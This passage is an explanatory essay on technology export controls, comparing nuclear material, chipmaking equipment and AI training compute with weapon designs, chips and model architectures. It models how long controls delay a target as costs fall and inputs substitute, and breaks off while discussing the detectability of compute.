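# Placing technology controls on inputs whose costs do not fall

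## Technology controls and the choice of what to restrict

A technology control is a legal or agreed restriction on who may obtain an item, a material, a machine or a piece of knowledge. Governments impose such controls on technologies that a hostile state or group could turn into weapons or military advantage. Many of these technologies also have civilian uses and are called "dual-use". Before 1940 the United States had no peacetime mechanism for such controls, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, and American firms could sell almost anything to Germany, Italy or Japan almost until war broke out. The law that Congress passed in July 1940 let the President curtail exports of both military equipment and the machinery, tools and materials needed to make it.

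Technology controls lose their effect as the target country smuggles the item in, learns to make it, or finds a way to do without it. How soon this happens seems to depend a good deal on what the government chose to restrict. One school of thought favours restricting inputs whose cost to an outsider falls slowly or not at all while the control is in force. On this view, the nuclear material in a bomb is a better target than the bomb's design, and the most advanced machine in a chip factory is a better target than the chip.

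### How governments restrict a technology

The most familiar instrument is the export licence. A firm that wants to send a listed item abroad must first ask its government, which may refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* sets out the American procedure for dual-use goods. The exporter finds the item's classification number on the list, notes the reasons for the control (such as national security or nuclear nonproliferation) and looks up the destination in a chart. If the chart marks the destination under any of those reasons, the shipment needs a licence unless an exception applies. In the worked example, a firm wants to ship a $10,000 item to Chad. The item is controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons, and the chart marks Chad only under national security, which is enough to require a licence. The shipment exceeds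 the $5,000 limit for one exception, so the firm must find another or apply for a licence.

A licence rule in one country achieves little if a firm in another country will fill the order, so suppliers coordinate. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, calls such an arrangement a cartel and argues that fewer countries can acquire what a nuclear weapons programme needs when suppliers form one. "Cartel" is a little strong for the best-known example, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 participating governments. Its guidelines are not legally binding, by its own account it has no mechanism for limiting supply, and each government decides on its own licences. The participants share conditions of sale, lists of the items those conditions cover, and notice of one another's refusals to export dual-use items, so that a buyer refused by one government cannot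 simply go to the next. CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated controls against the Soviet bloc, did similar work for a wider range of goods.

Under inspection, the recipient can have the item, and inspectors then check what happens to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, which its *Safeguards explained* describes as technical measures for independently verifying that a state is not misusing nuclear facilities or diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. States accept these measures by agreement. Licences and inspections are also used together. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's Trigger List is so named because the sale of any item on it triggers a requirement for safeguards in the buyer's country.

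A domestic threshold places legal duties on anyone within a government's jurisdiction who carries out an activity on a large enough scale. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and assess the model's dangers. This is a much milder control than refusing a licence, because the activity is still allowed, but both controls assume that the dangerous activity is large enough to find and measure.

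Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, reviewed American use of such controls during and after the Cold War. They found that cooperative management of nuclear technology, in which suppliers and recipients agree on rules and ways to check compliance, was weaker than some would have liked but more stable and successful than attempts to deny the Soviet bloc advanced conventional technology. Nuclear controls may therefore have lasted partly because of inspection and consent rather than the cost of the material, which complicates any comparison between nuclear material and other targets.

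### What a control can act on

The American control list sorts its entries into five groups: equipment and components; test, inspection and production equipment; materials; software; and "technology", meaning technical know-how. These groups cover nearly all the options for a government, which can restrict a finished item, the machine that makes it, the material that goes into it, or the knowledge of how to make it. The list has no category for large activities, such as operating a reactor or training a large AI model. Because an activity does not cross a border, a government has to control it through inspections or a domestic threshold.

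Knowledge is probably the hardest of these to restrict, though governments try. Under American rules, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own laboratory counts as exporting it to the engineer's home country and may need a licence, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a deemed export?* explains. The same rules exempt fundamental research of the kind scientists ordinarily publish, so an openly published paper on a new AI model design generally falls outside the control. Gallagher and colleagues expect attempts to deny access to a technology to fail where it consists almost entirely of software. They think denial is more likely to work where raw materials or components come from few sources and a government can control the flow of physical goods.

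Finished items are easier to describe in a regulation, but a seller can design around the description. After the United States restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, the American chip designer Nvidia kept supplying Chinese customers with slightly slower ones. The Commerce Department judged that these gave "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. A year later, the government extended the rules to many more chips and much more of the equipment for making them, according to the Washington think tank CSIS (2025).

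In 1976, a Pentagon task force under the industrialist Fred Bucy urged something like the current preference for restricting production equipment rather than products. Such restrictions are now usually called "chokepoint" controls. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* traces the current version to articles that Carrick Flynn and Saif Khan published at Georgetown University in 2020. It opposes the idea and quotes with approval the view that every such scheme, however narrowly drawn, leaves gaps. "Bottleneck" is a more neutral word for an input that every practical route to a capability needs and that few parties can supply. Whether a given input is a bottleneck is a factual matter, and the Cornell Policy Review's *Chips and Consequences* rightly describes early American chip policy as resting on the assumption that restricting a few critical inputs would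 be enough to slow a rival down.

A country that cannot buy a restricted input may be able to make it. The nuclear suppliers' original control list covered items specially designed for nuclear use. Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, bought industrial equipment that was not on the list and used it to build items that were. In 1992 the supplier governments adopted a second list, for dual-use goods. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group considers adding an item to this list, participants ask whether proliferators have sought it, whether it can be controlled, and whether controlling it would be useful. They also consider the number of possible suppliers, the size of the civilian market, the quantities a weapons programme would need, and alternative technical paths. Cost is not a stated criterion, although several of the criteria, such as a small number of suppliers, tend to go with a high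 cost.

### Delay, denial and the end of a control

A technology control can deny a target a capability for as long as the control stands, or only delay the date the target gains it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), written for the US Congress, concluded that export controls were unlikely to stop a determined state in the long run but could raise its costs and give other policies time to work. Nearly thirty years later, Gallagher and colleagues similarly concluded that denial through post-Cold War controls on weapons of mass destruction had "slowed but rarely stopped" determined buyers. Both effects can occur in the same country. Pakistan abandoned an effort to produce plutonium when outside assistance ended, the Office of Technology Assessment noted, but it built up a uranium enrichment programme that relied heavily on theft, smuggling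 and the black market.

Delay may be all that a government wants. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, laid out a policy that the Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* summarises as keeping an absolute lead over China in key technologies, or as large a lead as possible. A lead is partly a matter of time, so a control can serve that policy without denying a technology permanently. The benefit is how much later the target reaches the capability than it otherwise would have. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the control, so every estimate of the delay involves some guesswork. The delay could also be shorter than the control's supporters hope, because denial has spurred target countries to develop the technology themselves.

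The lifetime of a control is the time until a determined target can reach the capability despite the restriction. People variously date the end of a control to the first leak, the first workable copy, production at scale, or the formal end of the rule, so two analysts can agree on every fact about a control and still disagree about whether it has failed.

Leaks often come early and may matter little. The Office of Technology Assessment gave several reasons why a buyer who has found an illicit seller still faces difficulties. He may need larger quantities than illicit deals can supply. He may be unable to get spare parts and technical service, or may have to fall back on a costlier method of production. The discovery of one illicit purchase can also alert exporting governments to the whole programme. Leaks of production machines are more serious because a machine, unlike a batch of material,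 goes on producing for as long as its owner can maintain it. Mastanduno (2025) recounts that in 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had quieter and more sophisticated propellers than any the Soviet Union had produced before. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machinery in breach of CoCom's rules.

The first workable copy of a restricted item shows only that the target can make it. In August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip, a class of chip that American restrictions were meant to keep out of its reach. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the chip on older equipment. Yields were reportedly low, according to Wilse-Samson in *High Technology Competition*, meaning that many of the chips on each silicon wafer did not work. To produce at scale, the target must make the item in the quantity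 and at the cost that its purpose requires, and a demonstration on a single product is weak evidence that it can.

The date a rule formally ends is the least useful measure of how long it was effective. CoCom's members abolished it in the spring of 1994 because their adversary, the Soviet Union, had collapsed, regardless of the state of the technology it controlled. A rule can also remain in force long after every serious target has found a way around it.

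For comparing one target with another, a control lasts as long as the target cannot obtain or make enough of what it needs. How much is enough depends on the capability. A few nuclear weapons can transform a country's strategic position, so a control on nuclear material is seriously weakened once the target has made enough for a few bombs. A few advanced chips have no such effect, so the sensible test for a chip control is whether the target can produce chips at scale, and the control may remain useful for years after the first domestic chip appears.

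### Three pairs of targets

Fissile material is highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, either of which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the useful isotope, so a state must either raise that share in an enrichment plant or breed plutonium in a reactor and separate it chemically from the spent fuel. A weapon design is the knowledge of how to bring the material together so that it explodes. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that designing and building a primitive bomb is easier than producing the material, but this judgment does not apply to advanced designs.

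A lithography machine prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers. It projects light from a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern or deposit new material, and a factory repeats this cycle dozens of times to make a chip small enough to carry through customs in a pocket. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells commercially, use light of 13.5 nanometres. The previous generation, immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV), uses 193-nanometre light and a film of water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image.

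A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training determines their values. A computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. The largest training runs use many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A model's architecture specifies how it combines its numbers with an input. Researchers at Google published the most influential architecture, the transformer, in 2017, in a paper that anyone can download.

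These pairs differ in what they contrast. Fissile material is a substance, an EUV machine is a piece of equipment and a training run is an activity. Weapon designs and architectures are knowledge, but chips are objects, and training runs use them. A result from one pair may therefore not apply to another.

Controls on fissile material, EUV machines and large training runs may last longer than controls on weapon designs, chips and model architectures. If they do, cost may not be the reason, because expensive inputs also tend to be bulky, conspicuous and available from only a few suppliers, and any of these traits could explain the difference. Whether the claim that "costs do not fall" is true also depends on which cost is meant: the price a customer pays the existing supplier, what an outsider would have to spend to make the input independently, or the cost of the amount needed for a fixed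 capability. These can move in opposite directions. For example, a frontier training run can become more expensive every year while last year's capability becomes cheaper to reproduce.

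## Which costs have to stay high

The price of a restricted input can hold steady for decades while the input becomes less important. A falling "cost" could mean a fall in any of four quantities.

The unit price, p, is what a customer pays for one kilogram of material, one machine or one arithmetic operation. The quantity, q, is the number of units that a fixed capability requires. Although q is an amount rather than a cost, halving it cuts the bill as much as halving p does. The third figure is the cost of building one's own source, which may be the only one that matters for a country that no supplier will serve. The fourth is the cost of the cheapest way to get the same capability without the input.

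### One cost flat, another collapsing

Coal is a good example because the record is long. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) traces the cost of coal-fired electricity in the United States from 1882 to 2006. After inflation, the price of coal rose and fell with no long-term trend. The earliest power plants turned less than 3 per cent of the energy in coal into electricity, and by the 1960s the average plant turned about a third, so the coal needed for a unit of electricity fell more than tenfold. Between 1902 and 1970, better efficiency took about 15 cents (in 2006 money) off the cost of a kilowatt-hour, while changes in the coal price added less than one cent.

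The same thing can happen much faster. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score on eight Nvidia H100 chips as quickly as possible. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses it to measure progress. The chips and the target stay the same, so the time shows how much chip use the task needs. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 2 minutes 20 seconds by the autumn of 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. In May 2026, djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, reported a record of 81.2 seconds. At $3 an hour per chip, the cost of a run drops from $18 to about 54 cents. H100 rents have risen 35 per cent since January 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, and an increase of that size would raise the 54 cents to 73 cents. Contestants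 tune their code to one small task, so the speed of this fall is a poor guide for developers of large models.

When p and q both fall, the reductions multiply. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Computing power per dollar doubled about every two years, and the number of operations needed halved every nine months. At those rates, p falls fourfold and q fortyfold over four years. Together that is a reduction of about 160-fold, close to the 200-fold reduction that the prices imply. Most of it came from q. A restriction on chips raises p but does not directly stop q from falling.

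Cheaper operations can also reduce training costs more than using fewer operations does. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* compares the original training of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with a 2024 replication and attributes roughly a tenfold saving to cheaper operations and a threefold saving to needing fewer of them. A chip restriction would have targeted the larger source of savings in this case.

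The cost of one's own source can change independently of both p and q. A monopolist may raise its prices year after year while published research and a growing supply of trained engineers make its machine easier to copy. Gas centrifuges, for instance, made a small enrichment plant feasible for states that could not buy enriched uranium from anyone. Unlike a price, this cost comes mostly before the first unit is produced. A country may spend money for ten years without producing anything and then, once the plant works, produce for little more than the running costs.

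### How much delay a control adds

A simple model with round numbers as inputs illustrates how the speed of these changes affects how long a control lasts.

Suppose a capability costs C = p × q, and C falls by a factor r each year, so that r = 2 means the cost halves annually. The target can devote means B to the capability, and these grow by a factor g a year. With no control, the target gets there after t years, when the falling cost meets the growing means:

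C / r^t = B × g^t, which gives t = ln(C/B) / ln(r × g)

A control that multiplies the cost by m changes the first logarithm to ln(m × C/B). The difference between the two dates is the delay that the control adds:

added delay = ln(m) / ln(r × g)

With constant means (g = 1), the results in years are as follows.

| Yearly fall in cost | m = 2 | m = 10 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.05 (about 5% a year) | 14 | 47 | 94 |
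| r = 2 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| r = 3 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| r = 6 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

A leaky control that only doubles the cost of the input whose cost falls slowly lasts longer than a severe one that multiplies the cost of a rapidly cheapening input by 100. If an input's cost halves every year, a government would have to multiply that cost by more than 100 trillion for the control to last 47 years.

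The formula does not include the starting cost or budget. Controlling a billion-dollar input adds the same delay as controlling a thousand-dollar one if both get cheaper at the same rate and the target cannot yet afford either. A high starting cost delays the date when the target would succeed without the control, but it does not increase the delay that the control adds. This school of thought should therefore look for inputs whose costs fall slowly, and "expensive" is a misleading shorthand for them.

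A target that can already afford the capability faces a shorter delay than the table shows. If it can spend five times the uncontrolled cost, a control that raises the cost tenfold leaves it short by only a factor of two. The delay is then one year at r = 2 instead of 3.3, and 14 years at r = 1.05 instead of 47. A target that can spend more than ten times the uncontrolled cost is not delayed. Large states may well be in this position for many inputs.

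Real technologies cover most of the range in the table. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses the cost histories of 66 technologies to estimate a yearly rate of change for each. At those rates, a tenfold control would add about 2.7 years for DNA sequencing, 4.6 for transistors, 23 for solar panels and 115 for aluminium. Crude oil showed no significant downward trend. The cost of American nuclear electricity rose by an estimated 14 per cent a year, so falling costs would not erode a control on an input with that history. These are open-market costs of ordinary goods, and forty years of aluminium data are too few to extrapolate over a century. The spread between the fastest and slowest items is more believable than any single figure. For AI, Willison (2026) reproduces an estimate that the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level fell from about $43,000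 in 2019 to about $73 in early 2026, or by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, a tenfold control adds two and a half years.

### Growing means

In the formula, r and g have the same effect. If the cost is completely flat (r = 1) and the target's means grow by 5 per cent a year, the tenfold control adds 47 years, as it did when the cost fell and the means were flat. It adds 24 years if means grow by 10 per cent a year, and 3.3 years if they double annually. If costs halve and means grow by half every year, the control adds 2.1 years, the same as when costs fall threefold a year and means are flat. A flat cost therefore permanently denies the input only to a target whose means are also flat, and a country with a fast-growing economy can outgrow the control even if the input never gets cheaper.

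Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds a comparable effect in a model of two countries that agree to pause AI development. The follower is six months behind and catches up partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. If the leader halts and the follower continues at full speed, the follower catches up in 12 months. If both pause for two years while their computing capacity keeps growing, and the follower then secretly resumes, it catches up in only 5.74 months, although the capability gap is the same. The exact times mean little because Gan assumed the inputs, such as computing capacity that doubles every six months, but the follower catches up faster after the pause simply because it has more computing capacity.

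### The cheapest way around

The discussion so far applies to a target with only one way to reach the capability. If there are several ways, the control lasts only until the target can afford the cheapest uncontrolled one, and that date may depend little on the cost of the restricted input.

Suppose the target has means of 100 and the capability would cost 100 without a control. The government's control multiplies this cost by ten, and the cost then falls by a factor of 1.05 a year, so by the earlier calculation the control would last 47 years. But another route, which does not use the restricted input, costs 400 and gets 20 per cent cheaper each year. The target can afford that route in a little over six years, and the control then stops working. Making the restriction twice as strict would not delay this, and neither would the input's continued high cost, because the target can get the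 capability without buying the input.

Routes like this are easy to miss because they look impractical at first. Farmer and Lafond put the price of solar panels at about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. An official listing possible replacements for coal in 1956 would hardly have included solar panels. To judge how long a control will work, a government needs to identify the alternatives and forecast the price of each, as well as know its current price.

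With chips, alternatives have already appeared. Manufacturers can print fine patterns in several passes on older lithography machines, though this takes longer and wastes more chips. Chinese firms can also replace a restricted part with another supplier's, or redesign the product to work without it. A 2024 CSIS analysis quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that these "design-out" and "design-around" responses make controls "less effective as a longer-term barrier".

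### Perfect and partial bottlenecks

How easily a target can get around a restriction depends on how well other inputs can replace the one it lacks. In a perfect bottleneck, the scarcest input limits output, and more of any other input does not help. A workshop with ten bicycle frames and six wheels can build only three bicycles, however many more frames it buys. In a partial bottleneck, other inputs can make up for some of the shortage. For example, a workshop short of steel might use less of it by cutting it more carefully.

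Economists measure this room with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. It describes how strongly producers shift from one input to another when their relative prices change. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula in which two inputs, K and L, combine to give an output. With equal weight on each input, it reads:

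output = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 the inputs are perfect complements, like frames and wheels. Between 0 and 1 they are still complements, and a shortage of one caps output. At exactly 1 the formula simplifies to the square root of K × L. Output then has no cap, but raising it takes ever larger amounts of the plentiful input. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and a producer can produce with only one of them.

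Suppose a producer uses one unit each of K and L, and a control then takes away 90 per cent of its K. At σ = 2 the producer can restore its output with 2.8 units of L. At σ = 1 it needs ten. At σ = 0.5 even an infinite supply of L would bring output back to only a fifth of its former level. But if the control takes away only 20 per cent of K, a third more L makes up the whole loss, even at σ = 0.5. Controlling a partial bottleneck may thus stop a target that loses nearly all its supply but have little effect on one that can still smuggle in most of what it needs.

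σ is hard to estimate. Whitfill and Wu studied how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their resources between computing power and researchers from 2014 to 2024. When they took computing power as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. When they took the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, the same data gave −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean a perfect bottleneck.

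The gap arises because one estimate uses the price of an operation (p) and the other uses the price of a frontier-scale experiment (p × q), which takes more operations every year. Compared with researchers' wages, the price of an operation fell steeply, while the price of an experiment rose. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because the sample has 27 observations and the researchers assumed, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

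Compute is also only one possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour and data as other inputs that could hold back AI progress, and whether each one does depends on how complementary the inputs are. A government that restricts one input because it assumes that input is the bottleneck is usually guessing the elasticity of substitution, σ.

### Why the stubborn input takes over the bill

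When inputs are complements, an input that stays expensive makes up a growing share of the total cost as the others get cheaper. Suppose a capability needs two inputs that cost 50 each, and the cost of one falls by 30 per cent a year while the other does not change. After five years the first input costs 8.4, and the unchanged input makes up 86 per cent of the total of 58.4. The total fell by 15 per cent in the first year but by only about 6 per cent in the fifth, and it can never go below 50. In the earlier formula, r for the whole capability falls towards r for the input whose cost falls most slowly.

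A control on the input whose price does not fall therefore becomes stronger over time. If a government multiplies that input's price by ten, it multiplies the total cost by 5.5 at the start and by 8.7 after five years. The same restriction on the input that gets cheaper also multiplies the total by 5.5 at the start, but by only 2.3 after five years. This difference is probably the best purely economic reason for controlling inputs whose prices do not fall.

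How much of the target's spending goes to an input whose cost does not fall depends on how easily the target can substitute cheaper inputs. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) notes this for scientists and computing power, assuming a constant elasticity of substitution (σ). In the example, the input's share after five years rises to 86 per cent if inputs must be used in fixed proportions (σ = 0) and to about 71 per cent at σ = 0.5, stays at 50 per cent at σ = 1, and falls to 14 per cent at σ = 2. Cost share therefore doesn't show whether an input is a bottleneck, because a part that makes up 1 per cent of a product's cost can be impossible to replace, and engineers have a strong reason to use less of an input that makes up most of the cost.

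Coal-fired electricity partly followed this pattern. Once plants stopped getting more efficient in the 1960s, the coal price became the main influence on fuel costs, and McNerney and colleagues conclude that it sets a fluctuating floor under the cost of the electricity. Even if plants became much cheaper to build, the electricity would still cost at least as much as the coal burned to make it. But construction costs rose after 1970, partly because of pollution controls, and fuel and capital now contribute about equally to the total cost.

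The same researchers suggest that coal showed no trend because people can store and trade it. If its price were predictably falling or rising, speculators would trade on the prediction until it no longer held. Weapons-grade uranium and lithography machines have no such market, so if their costs stay high it must be for other reasons.

### Where the model breaks down

The multiplier m is the least reliable number in the formula because nobody can read it off a market price. Asianet Newsable reports that rents for Nvidia's H200 chip rose 160 per cent between January and October 2026, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz attributes to strong demand for computing. Someone who saw a rise that large in a country under export controls could easily mistake it for an effect of the controls. The multiplier also differs between buyers. A large state with its own intelligence service may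 pay a small premium for smuggled goods that a terrorist group could not get at any price. The multiplier can also shrink as smugglers gain experience. If it halves every year, it affects the control's lifetime in the same way as if the cost itself halved every year.

The values of m and r are probably related, though it is convenient to treat them as independent. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a Brookings article for the claim that chip controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. If so, making a control stricter also increases r, and the government loses some of the delay it would otherwise gain.

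Costs fall unevenly and sometimes rise. The construction cost of American coal plants fell until 1970, rose until about 1990 and then levelled off, so a forecast made in 1969 from the long-term trend would have got the direction wrong. Farmer and Lafond treat costs as a random walk, in which each year's unexpected change carries over into every later year, so forecast errors grow with time. They still found long-term trends consistent enough to be useful. Expert forecasts did worse in at least one relevant case, underestimating the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades.

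Such errors matter most where the predicted delays are longest. If r is 1.10 instead of 1.05, the tenfold control adds 24 years instead of 47. An error of the same size at r = 2 changes the delay by about six weeks. One can be fairly sure that a control will last longer on an input whose cost falls slowly than on one whose cost falls quickly, and still have almost no idea how long it will last.

The quantity needed may not shrink by a steady factor. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) describes two ways a system can come to need less training data. Each unit of data may become more useful, as the formula assumes, in which case the requirement never reaches zero. Or something else, such as simulated data, may replace a fixed amount of it. Enough replacements of this kind remove the need for the input entirely, and no value of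 m can prolong the control beyond that date.

Finally, how much the target spends is a political decision. An economy may grow by 5 per cent a year, but a government that feels threatened can multiply the budget of one programme by ten in a single year. If a control that raises the cost of an input tenfold also provokes that budget increase, the target gets the technology on the same date as it would have with neither the control nor the extra money. This is true whether the input's cost never falls or halves every year.

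## The argument for controlling inputs that stay expensive

A slow fall in cost lengthens the delay that a control adds, provided that the target needs the input and a government can keep it out of the target's hands. The full argument for controlling inputs that stay expensive therefore has five premises:

1. Every practical route to the capability needs the input.
2. The input stays expensive for outsiders, who must either buy it illicitly or build a source of their own.
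3. The quantity of the input that the capability needs does not shrink.
4. A government can see the input, count it and withhold it.
5. The input's suppliers are few and willing to cooperate.

The argument is that a control on an input that stays expensive lasts longer than a control on an item that gets cheaper or that the target learns to use less of.

Both controls may fail. The conclusion is only that the control on the input that stays expensive would fail later, with no number of years given. Only the second and third premises concern cost. The others determine whether the control works at all, since an input's high cost does not help a government that cannot find it. Every premise must also remain true for as long as the control is in force, which is much harder to show than that it is true today.

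### Does every route need the input?

Officials tend to identify chokepoints by market share, so a product looks like one if American firms sell nearly all of the world's supply. Dallas, in *Rethinking Export Controls*, a 2024 paper for the Wilson Center in Washington, warns that some of these are "mirage" chokepoints. A high share of current sales does not show that buyers need the product to reach their goal. In his view, a chokepoint works only if production runs in a straight line, with each stage feeding the next, and the target cannot do without the final product.

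Dallas describes four ways around a chokepoint that Chinese firms have tried or might try. A firm can redesign its product. Huawei, for example, might build its 5G base stations with 28-nanometre chips instead of more advanced 14-nanometre ones by reworking the software and the system. A firm can also get the same result from another layer of the industry. Under the rules when he wrote, a Chinese company that could not import the best AI chips could still buy them for a data centre abroad and train its models there. Third, a firm can adopt open-source designs such as RISC-V, a free instruction set for chips that the export rules do not cover. Finally, it can move its engineers into a neighbouring field that also has military uses, such as robotics. In that case the control on the original product holds, but the government may still miss its aim.

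Several of these routes are conjecture, as he admits, and some are costly. For example, linking many simple chips to replace a few advanced ones costs more and works less efficiently. A defender of the premise can fairly answer that a route which multiplies the cost tenfold is not practical. But the premise then depends on the price of the cheapest way around the control, which market share does not measure.

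Real bottlenecks exist, and Dallas gives the example of Android, Google's operating system for phones. By mid-2014 hardly any other Google product worked in China, yet Android still ran on 78 per cent of the country's mobile devices. American controls then cut Huawei off from Google's updates and apps, and in 2021 the company announced its own operating system. Software engineers who examined it found that it was Huawei's version of Android with little changed except the name. Huawei planned to release a version without any Android code in 2024, so even this bottleneck may be temporary.

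Android's basic code is free for anyone to copy, but Huawei could not reproduce the network of millions of developers and users that makes the system worth having. An input can thus be free and still be extremely expensive for an outsider to replace, so the second premise has to refer to the outsider's cost of replacing the input, not its market price.

### What keeps an input expensive for outsiders

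Refusing to sell an input gives the target a reason to build its own source. Kevin Wolf, a former US assistant secretary of commerce, told the Senate in 2023 that the United States rarely has a monopoly over a commercial technology and could rarely keep one for long. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for governing AI through computing power, but they expect that denying China AI chips will strengthen its incentive to build a supply chain free of American involvement. They think building one would be incredibly hard.

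A rival with an incentive to build something may still lack the skill to do it. EUV machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, and much of what the engineers learned is probably not written down. The classic statement of this point is the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), written by a task force under Fred Bucy, a Texas Instruments executive. The task force's four subcommittees, on airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, all concluded that design and manufacturing know-how, "the detail of how to do things", mattered more than anything else a rival could acquire.

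The task force considered products far less important to control than know-how. It found that taking a product apart rarely reveals how the maker currently designs and manufactures it. The buyer gains the use of the product, while a country that learns to manufacture it can keep making it and use the same skills to improve it. The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. Factories delivered ready to run came first, followed by licences with extensive teaching. The sale of a product without maintenance and operating data came fourteenth, and trade exhibits came last. The task force therefore wanted officials to approve most product sales quickly and spend their time on the few transactions that involved teaching.

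The four subcommittees themselves called the ranking arbitrary and offered no measurements to support it. Their members were also largely executives from firms such as Boeing, Intel and General Electric, which had products to sell and would have welcomed lighter controls on them. But the members knew from experience how difficult it is to set up a production line, and the subcommittees agreed closely despite working separately.

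The task force's second priority was production equipment, especially what it called "keystone" equipment, meaning a machine that completes a production line and allows the factory to use the line fully. It identified this equipment by its uniqueness, and cost was not among the criteria. If a line needs one special machine and everything else on it is general-purpose, the special machine is the one to control. The task force thought that a buyer would learn little from the machine itself, which would not convey the product's design or an understanding of the whole process. It ranked equipment sold with know-how sixth and equipment sold without it eleventh. For a country that already had most of the line, however, the machine might be the only means of rapid production. Today's advocates of equipment controls have in effect moved the task force's second priority to first place.

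It is less clear whether know-how is a bottleneck. The Defense Science Board task force described it as "hard earned and hard learned" and thought a firm was unlikely to give it away by accident, as would be expected of a bottleneck. It also called the release of know-how irreversible, because nobody can take it back or control how the recipient uses it, and the recipient can build further advances on it. The task force therefore rejected end-use promises and inspections for know-how, although governments relied on both for computers.

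Before a transfer, know-how is slow and costly to acquire, and a government can restrict it by restricting the few people and firms able to teach it. After the transfer, the restriction is worthless. Know-how that people learn by practice is the most likely to stay scarce, whereas anyone can copy a written design or a published model architecture without a teacher and at almost no cost.

Some knowledge goes out of date so fast that a supplier can, in effect, withdraw it by withholding updates. Dallas gives the example of chip design software. Chip factories revise the technical files it relies on, sometimes monthly for the most advanced processes, and check the user's licence each time. A company with a pirated copy would have to steal the new version and redo its designs after each revision.

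For machines, know-how is probably the best reason to expect an outsider's costs to stay high. Because those costs depend on know-how, they may barely move for a decade and then drop sharply when a team of experienced engineers changes employer, rather than fall by a steady percentage each year.

### Needing less of the input

Engineers usually learn to get the same result from less of a costly input, and AI developers have done so with compute. Sastry and colleagues write that controlling compute works better when a given capability requires a lot of it, each unit is expensive, and using it at scale requires a large data centre, but that long-run trends are slowly weakening all three conditions. Their case for controlling compute, the most detailed one, therefore does not claim that compute satisfies the premises about price and quantity.

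They answer that a fixed level of capability takes less compute every year, but the frontier takes more. As long as larger training runs keep producing better models, only a few developers can afford to be at the frontier, and a government can regulate them through their compute. This works if the danger lies in having the best model, but not if it lies in a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, because that ability takes less compute every year wherever the frontier is. Sastry and colleagues accept this too. They suggest that compute controls may influence when a capability spreads, and to whom, more than whether it spreads, and that society should use the time to prepare defences.

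The Bucy task force concluded that export controls work best on technologies that are changing rapidly, meaning those in which there has been a recent breakthrough. This seems to contradict the preference for controlling inputs that change slowly. Few people understand a breakthrough at first, its owners know it is valuable, and a rival may need to build up new experience before using it. When both countries improve a technology in small steps, the gap narrows with or without controls.

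The two positions are compatible if they serve different aims. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival can control something that changes quickly, as long as its own industry keeps producing the next version. If it wants to keep the rival below a fixed level of capability, it needs to control an input that stays expensive.

### Seeing, counting and withholding

Sastry and colleagues recommend compute as a target because of four properties.

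Detectability is how easily outsiders can find the input in use. Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and buildings that use that much power are hard to hide.

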